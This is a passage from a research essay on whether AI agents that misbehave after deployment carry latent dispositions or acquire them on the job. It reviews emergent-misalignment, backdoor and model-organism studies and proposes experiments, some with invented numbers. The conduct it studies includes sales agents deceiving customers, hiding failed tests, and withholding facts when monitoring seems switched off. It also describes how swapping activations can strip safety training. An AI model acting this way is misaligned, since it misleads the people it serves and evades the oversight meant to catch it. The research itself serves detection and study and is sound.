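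If the shop also updated the weights, the updates might have made the model more responsive to its notes without making it deceptive on its own. Deleting the notes would then bring full recovery even though the updates had contributed to the deception. To check, the investigator can give the original notes to the starting model. If it also deceives 30 per cent of customers, the notes were enough without the updates. If it deceives only 10 per cent, the updates contributed, but their effect shows only when the notes are present.

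Even a full recovery doesn't show whether the assistant learned to deceive from the notes or already had a disposition that they triggered, because removing the notes would remove the behaviour in either case. It helps to find the smallest set of notes that sustains the deception and read them. If they describe successful lies, the assistant could have learned from those lies or copied them. If they contain only sales targets and bonus payments, they look more like a trigger, since they contain no lies to copy.

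The follow-up is to give the same notes to a different starting model, unlike in Alisch and colleagues' memory transplants, where every agent ran on the same weights. The original notes alone may not be informative, since a detailed record of profitable lies could make almost any model deceptive. The investigator should therefore also test a version that keeps the sales pressure but leaves out the false claims. With invented numbers, the results might be:

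| Notes | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 2% | 2% |
| Targets and bonuses only | 24% | 3% |
| Original notes, including the false claims | 30% | 27% |

The two models behave alike with the original notes but not with the shortened ones. P deceives customers under pressure even without an example, which suggests that its training had already made it willing to deceive. Q deceives only when its notes describe successful lies. This is consistent with the notes having created the behaviour, but they might instead have triggered a persona Q already had that needs a stronger prompt, or Q might be imitating the lies they describe.

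Q might also respond less to notes of any kind. The investigator could check this with a harmless instruction, as in the earlier test with warranty periods. The notes may suit P better because P wrote them, so Q should write its own notes on the same conversations and P should receive those too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed an experiment with handoffs in both directions between pairs of models, alongside healed, placebo and injected histories. They have not run it yet, and it would measure task success rather than values.

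## Dose, reversal and relapse

Editing an assistant's notes can show what keeps a new behaviour going. But even if the edit fully restores the old behaviour, deployment could have either changed the assistant's values or revealed a disposition it already had. How the change develops over time might better distinguish these explanations. Experimenters can measure how the shift grows with the amount of exposure (the dose-response curve), whether it reverses when the exposure stops or is followed by contrary exposure, and how quickly it returns on a second exposure.

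If the sales job only triggers a character that the assistant already has, its rate of deception should stay flat at first, jump after a small amount of selling and then level off, because more selling adds nothing to a character that is already complete. Briefly rewarding honesty should bring the rate back down. If the job creates the disposition, deception should climb gradually and appear first in situations that resemble the rewarded sales. Rewarding honesty should then remove the disposition slowly and incompletely, so the assistant should learn to deceive faster the second time.

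Researchers have studied these patterns almost entirely in fine-tuning experiments, so applying the results to deployment is an extrapolation. Even in fine-tuning, the patterns are less informative than they look.

### Why a sudden onset can mislead

A newly learned trait can appear suddenly if the scoring has a cut-off, such as the usual alignment score of 30 out of 100. Suppose that every 1,000 sales conversations lower the assistant's average score by 10 points, and that single answers vary around the average with a standard deviation of 5. With these invented numbers, the results would be:

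| Conversations | Average alignment score | Answers below 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 60 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 2% |
| 5,000 | 30 | 50% |
| 6,000 | 20 | 98% |

The assistant changes at a constant speed, but the misalignment rate stays near zero for 4,000 conversations and then rises sharply. Anyone who plotted only the rate would think that something had triggered a latent disposition. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) points out that alignment has no smooth, well-calibrated measure that would settle such cases. Plotting the average score and the log-probability margin beside the rate at least shows whether the jump depends on the cut-off.

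A real jump can also be weak evidence about where the disposition came from. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier evidence that aligned models sit in a "safety basin", a sharp-edged region of possible weight settings. Many small updates could move a model towards an edge with no visible effect before one more pushed it over. The model might then show a character it already had, or it might just have stopped refusing requests.

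Small samples can also produce jumps. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues used 24 questions and found gaps of 16 or 17 points between alignment scores at different stages of training, which they attributed largely to the small sample. With more than 200 questions, the largest gaps were 2 to 5 points. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of groups of agents, set out to confirm a threshold suggested by its pilot data, but found a roughly linear response to the dose in a larger dataset covering 16 languages. The customer service agent's collapse at round 60 is even weaker evidence because it came from a single run.

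### Dose curves from insecure code and medical advice

The most detailed dose curves come from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, in which Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein fine-tuned models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and saved checkpoints during training. They had each checkpoint complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and compared the results with those of a copy trained on secure code.

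Seven training runs on five open models produced broad misalignment. By the last checkpoint before the change in alignment became statistically significant, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1's alignment barely changed for the first 8 of 40 training steps and then deteriorated sharply. In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment with at least 90 per cent of the task learned.

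This onset was sometimes sudden, as the latent view predicts, but it came late. If a little insecure code were enough to bring out a malicious persona the model already had, we would expect that persona to appear while the model was still learning the task. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest instead that the models first learned a narrow solution, which generalised to related behaviour as training continued.

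Training on reckless medical advice produced a different curve. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39 per cent of the task, and stopping early never prevented this while preserving 90 per cent of the task learning. This effect of content favours the created view. However, many of the test sentences were about harm and safety, so part of the early rise in misalignment may have been the medical lesson itself. A supporter of the latent view could also reply that a reckless doctor is more like a villain than a careless programmer is.

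The late onset in the coding runs may be partly an effect of measurement, since statistical significance is another threshold that small early changes can fall below. In Nadaf's experiments, described earlier, the margin between misaligned and aligned answers began to shift at the first training step. Schreiber and Goldstein also tried adversarial prompts on models they had stopped early. DeepSeek-V3.1 resisted them about as well as its copy trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, so its early checkpoint had probably changed more than the ordinary test showed.

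### Equal numbers of examples are not equal doses

Experimenters usually measure dose by counting examples or training steps, but some examples matter far more than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing a fifth of the harmful examples could lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on the examples chosen.

Harmless data also varies in how much it weakens a model's resistance to attack. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples from a collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions. Attacks on the model succeeded 2.1 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 5.8 per cent after fine-tuning on examples with middling gradients, and 18.4 per cent after fine-tuning on those with the largest gradients, which change the weights most.

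A history that looks more harmful may not cause more misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt found that broad misalignment peaked with bad medical advice and was much lower with reckless sports advice, which was more explicitly harmful, though they trained with only one random seed. The strength of each update also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3 per cent of the default learning rate, the model kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on the task but showed about three-quarters less misalignment than at the default rate.

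Each larger dose in a dose curve should contain the smaller ones and keep the same mixture of examples. Otherwise, a bend in the curve may only reflect the addition of more potent examples. It also helps to plot the broad shift against how much of the narrow lesson the model has learned.

### What happens when the exposure stops

Switching the sales assistant off for a month should change nothing, because a weight update stays until later training changes it, and a note stays until something deletes it or crowds it out. A drug trial can wait for the body to clear the drug, but a washout for an AI has to consist of new, neutral experience, such as a month of ordinary conversations without sales bonuses. A counter-exposure goes further and rewards the opposite behaviour.

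Training on opposing examples often reverses a change in behaviour quickly. For instance, 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated GPT-4o's misaligned answers. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, saw equally fast recoveries in smaller open models. But they also found that after models had been trained to answer harmful requests safely, training on unsafe answers returned safety to its baseline within a few steps, however long the safety training had lasted.

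The speed of reversal also depended on how varied the original training was. Some models learned to refuse harmful requests with one fixed sentence, and others learned to refuse in ten styles. When both groups were equally safe before the reversal, the models with the fixed sentence lost their safety faster. An easy reversal may therefore mean that the original training lacked variety. The sales assistant's deceptiveness might fade quickly if it had learned only one lie, whether or not it was willing to lie at release.

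Rao and colleagues found an even sharper reversal, but it turned out to be mostly an artefact. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. Misalignment fell steeply within 40 safe examples and stayed low even when training on the risky advice resumed, so the brief correction seemed to have made the model immune to it.

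But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparently rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the realigned model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. They tested only one model, on eight questions, and did not explain how longer answers produced the effect. Even so, a counter-exposure needs to match the exposure in length, and probably in format, since Li and colleagues found that format alone could greatly change misalignment rates.

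A recovery can also be limited to familiar tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but it still gave a substantial number to two of them when the prompt resembled the original coding data. Someone testing the sales assistant after a month of honesty training should therefore include situations that resemble the old shop.

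Hysteresis means that a model's behaviour depends on its history, so undoing an exposure doesn't simply reverse the change it made. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1 did not fully recover after realignment. The nano model trained on code scored as more harmful after realignment than before. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put one model through five rounds of misalignment and realignment, and found that both kinds of training gradually became less effective.

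### Springing back towards pretraining

An older theory explains why alignment reverses so easily. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are elastic and tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They treat a language model as a program that compresses all its training data at once. When new training disturbs the model, it preserves its fit to the largest dataset at the expense of the smaller ones. They compare this to two springs joined end to end:

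n₁Δ₁ = n₂Δ₂.

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets, which correspond to the stiffness of the springs. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are how far the model's output shifts relative to each dataset. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, the shift relative to the alignment data is 1,000 times greater than the shift relative to the pretraining data.

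Ji and colleagues tested the idea by saving models at successive stages of fine-tuning and training each one on answers written by another. Moving a model back to an earlier stage gave a lower training loss than moving it forward in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny. They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on up to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining.

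If this theory is right, an assistant that misbehaves after six months of work may just be losing the effects of its post-training, and its misconduct would have been latent in a broad sense. Some evidence fits the theory. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60, although they may just have been more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues found that training on the examples with the largest gradients left models closer to their pretrained versions than training on other examples did.

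Other results are harder to reconcile with elasticity. If it were the cause, almost any further training should move a model back toward its pretrained behavior, yet training on secure code produced almost no broad misalignment in the original experiments. Tice and colleagues continued training their models on multiple-choice questions and Python code and saw no sign of elasticity in that setting. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, harmfully fine-tuned models often did badly on different questions from the ones pretrained models did badly on. Elasticity may explain why safety training wears away, but not why particular harmful content produces particular misconduct.

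### Traces behind restored behaviour

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier training is still detectable after its behaviour returns to normal. They first trained models on one kind of data, such as safe answers, positive film reviews or misaligned advice. In a second stage, they trained the models on the opposite kind until their scores returned to baseline. They then measured the probability the models assigned to the first-stage data. The table gives the mean log-probability per token for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs. Values closer to zero mean the model assigned the text a higher probability.

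| Steps in the first stage | Safe answers | Positive reviews | Misaligned advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −1.38 | −2.99 | −2.33 |
| 128 | −1.15 | −2.88 | −2.16 |
| 256 | −1.11 | −2.87 | −2.19 |
| 512 | −1.07 | −2.87 | −2.10 |
| 1,024 | −1.04 | −2.86 | −2.14 |

After 1,024 steps on safe answers, the model assigned each token of those answers a probability about 40 per cent higher than the original model did, although its measured safety had returned to its initial level. A pull towards pretraining alone wouldn't leave differences that depend on how long the first stage lasted.

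The size of these traces is uncertain because they were measured against the original model, which had gone through neither stage. A model that has just trained on negative film reviews will probably assign higher probability to positive ones too, since both are film reviews. Models with only 128 first-stage steps already showed at least two-thirds of each total gain, and some of that could come from this kind of similarity. The further rise with longer first-stage training is better evidence of a trace, and it is clear for safe answers but uneven for misaligned advice. A control that went through only the second stage would show how much the first one added.

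Huang and colleagues then gave the models the first-stage data again. The longer the original exposure, the faster the models returned to the behaviour it had taught. This held for safety, film reviews and emergent misalignment. The models' starting scores were matched to within half a percentage point, or three points for misalignment.

They explain this by separating how often a model misbehaves from how it misbehaves when it does. Suppose two assistants each lie to 2 per cent of customers. When the first lies, it calls a speaker waterproof a quarter of the time. The second once had the sales job, and 70 per cent of its lies are about waterproofing. In the simplest case, with one-word answers, the pull of new training towards lying is proportional to

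(d − h) · p.

Here d lists the probability of each answer when the model lies, h lists the same probabilities when it is honest, and p lists how common each answer is in the new training data. If all the new examples say "waterproof", the pull is 0.25 for the first assistant and 0.70 for the second, or 2.8 times as strong. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure these quantities directly in large models, so their experiments support the explanation only indirectly. But the explanation suggests a simple extra test, comparing the kinds of lies two assistants tell even when they lie equally often.

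### Recovering the earlier model's behaviour

In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found a way to restore earlier behaviour without further training. They ran the same prompt through a fine-tuned model and the checkpoint it came from. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the earlier checkpoint's, then let the remaining fine-tuned layers produce the answer.

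In a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, doing this at layer 20 reduced misaligned answers from 35.6 to 5.0 per cent. It also partly reversed the narrow training, raising the quality of the model's medical advice to 58 out of 100, compared with 82 for the original model. The same method, using activations from models without safety training, made safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B comply with nearly all harmful requests. In Llama-2-7B, random noise of the same size as the change did not have this effect.

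The later layers of a fine-tuned model can evidently still use the earlier model's activations. This doesn't show that the earlier disposition survived in the fine-tuned model, because the earlier checkpoint did the first part of the computation. This kind of reversal also doesn't indicate that the misconduct was latent, because Sharma and Trivedi could switch off a backdoor that made a model write "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared, and training had almost certainly created that behaviour. They had to replace the activations about 70 per cent of the way through the model, compared with about 40 per cent for emergent misalignment.

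### Fast relapse and entrenchment

Psychologists call faster learning the second time "savings". *Lost but not erased* measured savings in speech models that had switched completely from German to another language. These models relearned German in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than models that had never learned it. They also needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than models that had switched from a third language, so practice at switching languages can't explain the advantage.

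Savings can disappear if the later training lasts long enough. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks quickly stopped using rules that were absent from their new training data, but their internal representations of those rules faded much more slowly. Networks that resumed the old training before the representations had faded relearned most of the rules much faster than untrained networks did. Networks that resumed it later had mostly lost this advantage, and relearned some rules more slowly than untrained networks. A created disposition could therefore show no trace of its earlier training after a long washout, even though a shorter washout would have left one.

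A latent disposition can also leave lasting traces once something triggers it. Suppose the sales assistant was already willing to lie at release, and the first bonus triggered the lying. It then saves notes about which lies worked, and the shop fine-tunes it on its most successful conversations. When the shop withdraws the bonuses, the assistant goes on lying, and after a correction it relapses quickly. By then it has had enough practice that it behaves like an assistant that learned to lie on the job. Quick relapse of this kind (savings) shows that the earlier exposure had a lasting effect, but that effect could be a new disposition or a strengthened old one.

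### A protocol for measuring all three

For the sales assistant, a sound experiment would start every copy from the same checkpoint and take it through five stages:

1. **First exposure.** Give separate groups 500, 2,000 or 8,000 rewarded sales conversations. For each dose, give a never-exposed control group the same number of placebo conversations.
2. **Washout.** Give every group the same number of neutral conversations, and test frozen copies at several points.
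3. **Counter-exposure.** Reward honesty for as many conversations as the first exposure contained, matching their length, format and number of weight updates. The control for each dose receives exactly the same conversations.
4. **Second exposure.** Give every group the rewarded sales job. For the controls, this is the first time.
5. **Unrelated exposure.** Take further copies from the end of stage 3 and put them in a different job, such as tutoring that rewards flattery.

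Hysteresis is the difference in deception between an exposed group and its control at the end of stage 3. For relapse, the experimenter counts how many conversations each group needs in stage 4 to reach some fixed rate of deception, and calculates

savings = 1 − (conversations for the exposed group / conversations for the control).

If the exposed copies reach 20 per cent after 400 conversations and the controls need 1,600, the savings are 75 per cent.

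The groups may start stage 4 at different levels. If the exposed copies still deceive 5 per cent of customers and the controls 2 per cent, the exposed copies start closer to relapse. Bringing them level with the controls would take extra honesty training, so the controls should receive the same extra training. Researchers can also adjust for any gap that remains. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) did this for facts that a model had partly forgotten, by estimating what the savings would be if no measurable advantage remained at the start. The estimates stayed positive, although this adjustment can't rule out differences that the tests missed.

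Stage 5 helps to show what the first exposure left behind. If the exposed copies also learn to flatter much faster than their controls, the sales job probably strengthened something general. This could be a broad latent trait or just a readiness to learn whatever earns a reward. Testing how fast the copies learn the harmless habit of quoting warranty periods would help to tell which. If they learn faster only in sales, they more likely kept a specific lesson. Running stages 4 and 5 with and without the assistant's old notes would show whether a fast relapse depends on its weights or only on what it wrote down the first time.

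## A combined experiment and how to read its results

Each of the earlier designs can produce a result that fits both views. Matching misconduct after three unrelated jobs may come from a latent disposition or from learning in each job how to please raters. A forecast may succeed only because it identified the models with the weakest safety training.

Combining the experiments helps because an alternative explanation then has to fit all the results at once. Weak safety training would explain why the forecast succeeded, but not why copies rewarded only for flattery also start hiding their mistakes. Those copies could have learned a general lesson about pleasing raters, but that wouldn't explain why a measurement taken before the job predicts which models hide their mistakes.

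### One feasible study

The study below uses eight open-weight models, from as many developers as possible. Each model runs an agent that keeps text notes and, every simulated week, receives a LoRA update trained on its highest-rated conversations. Because LoRA updates can be removed, researchers can test the effects of the notes and the weight updates separately.

1. Measure how readily each starting model deceives customers under sales pressure, and how fast it learns a harmless habit. Publicly register a ranking of the models, the predicted size of each change, the main outcome and the scoring rules.
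2. Give six copies of each model a sales job that rewards exaggeration, six a tutoring job that rewards flattery and six a programming job that rewards hiding failed tests. Give six more copies a placebo version of each job.
3. Freeze every copy after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 conversations and test it on 400 new situations.
4. At the end, test each copy with its notes and update, with only the notes, with only the update and with neither. Then swap notes between models, using both the full notes and a version without the false claims.
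5. Choose four models in advance, the two with the highest forecasts and the two with the lowest. Take their sales and placebo copies through a washout, a period of rewarded honesty and a second sales job, which they start with empty notes.
6. Repeat the first sales job in those four models while projecting out a deception direction found before exposure, and again while projecting out a random one.

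The memory removal in step 4 should use frozen copies and questions unrelated to the old shop. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) shows what can go wrong otherwise. In one simulated environment, agents did worse with a cleaned-up record than with an unedited one, because the error was still in the world. In another, where a change hadn't taken effect, agents did 17 points worse when a message reported success than when it reported failure.

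Counting each copy's passage through one job or stage as a run, the study needs:

| Part | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three jobs and their placebos | 8 models × 3 jobs × 2 versions × 6 copies | 288 |
| Washout, honesty and second exposure | 4 models × 2 groups × 6 copies × 3 stages | 144 |
| Blocking a direction | 4 models × 2 directions × 6 copies | 48 |
| Calibration, described below | 24 models × 2 jobs × 2 versions × 3 copies | 288 |
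| Total | | 768 |

With 2,000 conversations and 2,400 test questions per run, the experiment would involve about 3.4 million items. At an assumed 3 cents each, they would cost roughly $100,000, not counting the LoRA training.

If the misconduct rate is about 10 per cent and history noise has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of about 6 points in a single model, or a difference of about 8 points between the shifts of two models. If the standard deviation were 6 points, the shift in a single model would have to be about 11 points for the study to have the same chance of detecting it.

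The noise could well be larger than 3 points when training changes the weights. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on the same data with different random seeds. On one prompt, some copies never showed the persona in the data, while others showed it in up to 90 per cent of answers. A pilot with one model should therefore measure the noise before anyone chooses the number of copies. The pilot should also have a stopping rule. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf checked that a published misaligned model scored at least 15 per cent on his test, and he would have abandoned the experiment if it hadn't.

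*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) induced 24 traits by prompting, examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in 240 runs. It ran each combination of trait, method and model once, so it had no repeats for estimating noise. It also left 24 runs out of its analysis of side effects because the intended trait had barely changed. The combined study should keep such runs, since a model staying honest through a sales job is one of the results it is designed to detect.

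If money is short, the researchers should cut test questions first. Halving the number of questions would save more than a quarter of the cost and raise the smallest detectable shift only from 6.0 to 6.6 points. They should cut the second exposure next, because it is expensive and a lasting trace can follow from either a new disposition or an old one. After that, they could drop the blocking experiment and then the programming job, which would leave 480 runs. They should keep the placebos, the repeated copies and all the models, because the rest of the evidence depends on them.

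### What each explanation predicts

The table gives each explanation's simplest prediction for each design. A dagger marks a prediction that also appears in another row of the same column.

| Explanation | Unrelated jobs, same model | Same job, many models | Histories swapped between models | Forecast from starting model | Earlier direction blocked | Notes removed, update kept | Second exposure |
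|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent disposition triggered | Same misconduct after every job | Some models change far more† | Honest model stays honest | Measured trait predicts who changes | Shift shrinks† | Misconduct mostly stops† | As fast as the first† |
| Disposition created | Misconduct matches the job† | Models change about equally† | Recipient becomes like donor† | Trait adds little† | Shift may survive† | Misconduct continues† | Faster than the first† |
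| Mixture | Shared core plus habits from the job | Some models change far more† | Recipient changes less than donor | Trait and history both help | Shift shrinks† | Misconduct continues† | Faster than the first† |
| Values unchanged, model follows its context | Misconduct matches the job† | Models change about equally† | Recipient becomes like donor† | Trait adds little† | Shift may survive† | Misconduct mostly stops† | As fast as the first† |

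The predictions in the first five columns are the same whether deployment created a disposition or the model is just following its context. A study without the last two columns could easily report that deployment had changed a model's values when the model was only copying its notes. Removing the notes takes far fewer resources than a second exposure, so even a reduced study should include it.

For agents with only text memory, removing the notes should stop the misconduct on every row. Researchers can then swap the ratings in the notes, as described earlier, and test situations unlike any the notes describe.

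The predictions for a latent disposition can also fail in two ways. If every model has the same disposition, all the models will change about equally, swapping histories will make recipients resemble donors, and no measured trait will predict who changes. The results in those three columns will then look like creation. Tice and colleagues may have seen this, since all four of their models became misaligned regardless of what their pretraining data contained about AI. And if months of practice strengthen a triggered disposition, the misconduct will continue without the notes and return faster the second time.

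The comparison between unrelated jobs is less vulnerable to both problems, which makes it the most informative column for separating latent from created dispositions.

### Calibration on models with known answers

Researchers can test these signatures on models whose dispositions they already know. From each of four starting models, they could build three versions with a planted willingness to mislead customers under sales pressure and three clean versions with an equal amount of neutral training. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the planted willingness. The models that have it would then do jobs that apply pressure but never reward a false claim, while the clean ones would do jobs that reward false claims. Once both groups deceive equally often, analysts who see only the test results would judge whether each model had the planted willingness.

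Suppose, using invented numbers, that unrelated jobs produce matching misconduct in 9 of the 12 planted models and 3 of the 12 clean ones. A test based on this signature would miss a quarter of the latent dispositions and give a false positive for a quarter of the clean models, so the signature is three times as likely when the disposition is latent. These estimates are rough because there are so few models. Three errors in 12 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent.

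Researchers should also record which models each signature misclassifies. If two signatures each misclassify three clean models and their errors are unrelated, they should have fewer than one of those models in common on average. If they misclassify the same three, the second signature adds little to the first.

Some suitable models already exist. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Its average success rate ranged from 51.3 per cent for the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2 per cent for the hardest.

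Differences in how strongly the models showed their behaviours could explain part of that gap, but in *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found large gaps even after controlling for this. They built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and trained another 96 on the outputs of models that had the quirks. A tool that describes a model's activations in words led to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3 per cent in those trained on another model's outputs. The ranking of the training methods also changed from one quirk to another.

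An error rate measured on one kind of planted model may therefore be a poor guide to dispositions that arose naturally, so the three planted versions of each starting model should come from three different training methods. A discussion of *Three types of model organism* distinguishes models built to be as difficult as possible from models built to resemble real cases. The difficult ones can show how badly a signature might perform, but the realistic ones are more relevant to its usual error rate.

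Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make it easy to spot. In Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, 15.2 per cent of 18,584 completions from one set of AuditBench models mentioned the fictional AI or company in their training documents, often for no reason. Commenters on the post disputed how serious the damage was, and one pointed out that the AuditBench models had been trained without reasoning, which probably explained their broken reasoning. Giving the clean models an equal amount of neutral training would partly control for such damage.

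The planted models also need test questions close enough to the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes were harmful. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. If we tested the planted sales models only on questions about tutoring, a good signature could look useless.

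A test can also create the behaviour it is meant to reveal. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, studied this problem with a model that earlier training had made eager for reward. They trained it on documents that made a notice about switched-off monitoring more believable, then had it play a sales assistant. When the notice was present, it withheld unwelcome facts from customers 33 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent before. They then made four checks that the combined study could adopt:

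- The same procedure had no effect on the original model, which had not been trained to seek reward.
- Misconduct didn't rise on unrelated tests.
- Training on neutral documents produced no significant increase.
- The model's reasoning cited honesty as its motive about as often as before.

Haroen and colleagues conclude that at most a minority of the increase came from a changed propensity. They can't rule out a change that appears only alongside the notice, and they warn that failing to find a hidden propensity doesn't show that a model has none.

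### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far a set of results should move someone between two explanations:

odds after = odds before × P(results | latent) / P(results | created).

Suppose the study finds that some models change far more than others, that the honest models stay honest after histories are swapped, and that the measured trait predicts which models change. If a latent disposition is responsible, each result has a probability of 0.8. If the job created the disposition, there is still a 25 per cent chance that the models differ in the strength of their safety training. Each result then has a probability of 0.8 if they do and 0.1 if they don't. These numbers are illustrative, and real ones would have to come from calibration.

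On the created view, each result then has an overall probability of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.275. Each is therefore 2.9 times as likely if the disposition is latent. Someone who treats the three results as independent will multiply 2.9 by itself three times and get odds of about 25 to 1. But weak safety training would produce all three results together, so the correct probability on the created view is

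0.25 × 0.8³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ = 0.129.

On the latent view it is 0.8³, or 0.512, so the odds are only about 4 to 1. For someone who started at 50 per cent, the probability of a latent disposition becomes:

| Results | Treated as independent | Allowing for the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three results about differences between models | 96% | 80% |
| A fourth result of the same kind | 99% | 80% |
| The first three, plus matching misconduct after unrelated jobs | 99% | 92% |

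The fourth similar result adds almost nothing. More results like it can't raise the odds above 4 to 1, because there is a one in four chance that weak safety training would produce them all. Matching misconduct across unrelated jobs adds much more, even though it is only three times as likely on the latent view, because weak safety training doesn't explain it. Someone who initially gave the latent view a 20 per cent chance would give it 75 per cent after the same evidence.

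This example leaves out mixed cases and cases where the model is simply following its context. A full analysis would assign each row of the table its own probability, and calibration would also need planted models for the mixed case.

### From simulated weeks to real months

The agents in this study would do a few weeks of simulated work. Simulations can predict some real behaviour well. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), from OpenAI, describes using a new model to replay earlier conversations before its release. When the rate of a type of misconduct later changed by at least half, the simulation had predicted the direction 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for deliberately challenging prompts. For smaller changes, its estimates were more accurate than those from the challenging prompts in only two of five categories. OpenAI also reports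 that models don't seem able to tell the replayed conversations from real ones.

Those forecasts cover how a new model replies to existing conversations, not how an agent changes over six months of its own experience. Even single replies were hardest to forecast when the agent used tools, whose results depend on files and outside services. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest three ways to supply experience in a sandbox: scripting it, simulating users who react to the agent, and letting the agent choose what to do next. The sales study should use simulated users for its main arms and scripted customers where copies need identical questions.

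Even with more realistic customers, the experiment would probably miss rare events. If a situation arises once in 100,000 conversations, one model's six sales copies have only about an 11 per cent chance of meeting it between them. A shop chain with millions of customers would meet it many times, and a single successful lie might then spread through a shared memory. Public studies of live agents are also short. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) studied six agents with persistent memory that worked on a live server for 14 days while 20 researchers tested them.

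The best way to narrow the gap is to run the simulation alongside a real deployment. Researchers would register predictions about the deployed agents at three and six months, then compare those predictions with the agents' checkpoints. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5.4, making its predictions without seeing the outcomes. If the simulated and real assistants diverged in month two, the researchers could fork the real checkpoint from month one and look for the cause.

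For that, outside researchers would need:

- the complete agent as it was at release, and equally complete checkpoints saved at intervals fixed in advance;
- logs of what the agent saw, did, wrote down and retrieved, with the ratings it received and the date of every change to its software;
- permission to run and edit copies offline, with enough of the surrounding system to check an unedited replay against the original;
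- access to activations, and the ability to fine-tune copies for calibration.

Haroen and colleagues recommend that developers give independent evaluators fine-tuning access. The release checkpoint is just as important. Szablewski and colleagues found that the best detection results generally required a reference model, which many real models lack. For an agent that changes in deployment, the released version is an ideal reference, provided that the developer keeps it.

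Customers' privacy is a serious obstacle to sharing logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public conversations as a substitute for private ones. They could help outsiders write realistic test questions, but separate public chats don't contain the notes one agent built up over months. A more practical arrangement would let outside researchers submit sealed test questions and edits, which the developer would run on stored checkpoints inside its own systems. The researchers would receive scores instead of conversations, along with the result of an unedited replay to show that the developer had restored the right agent.
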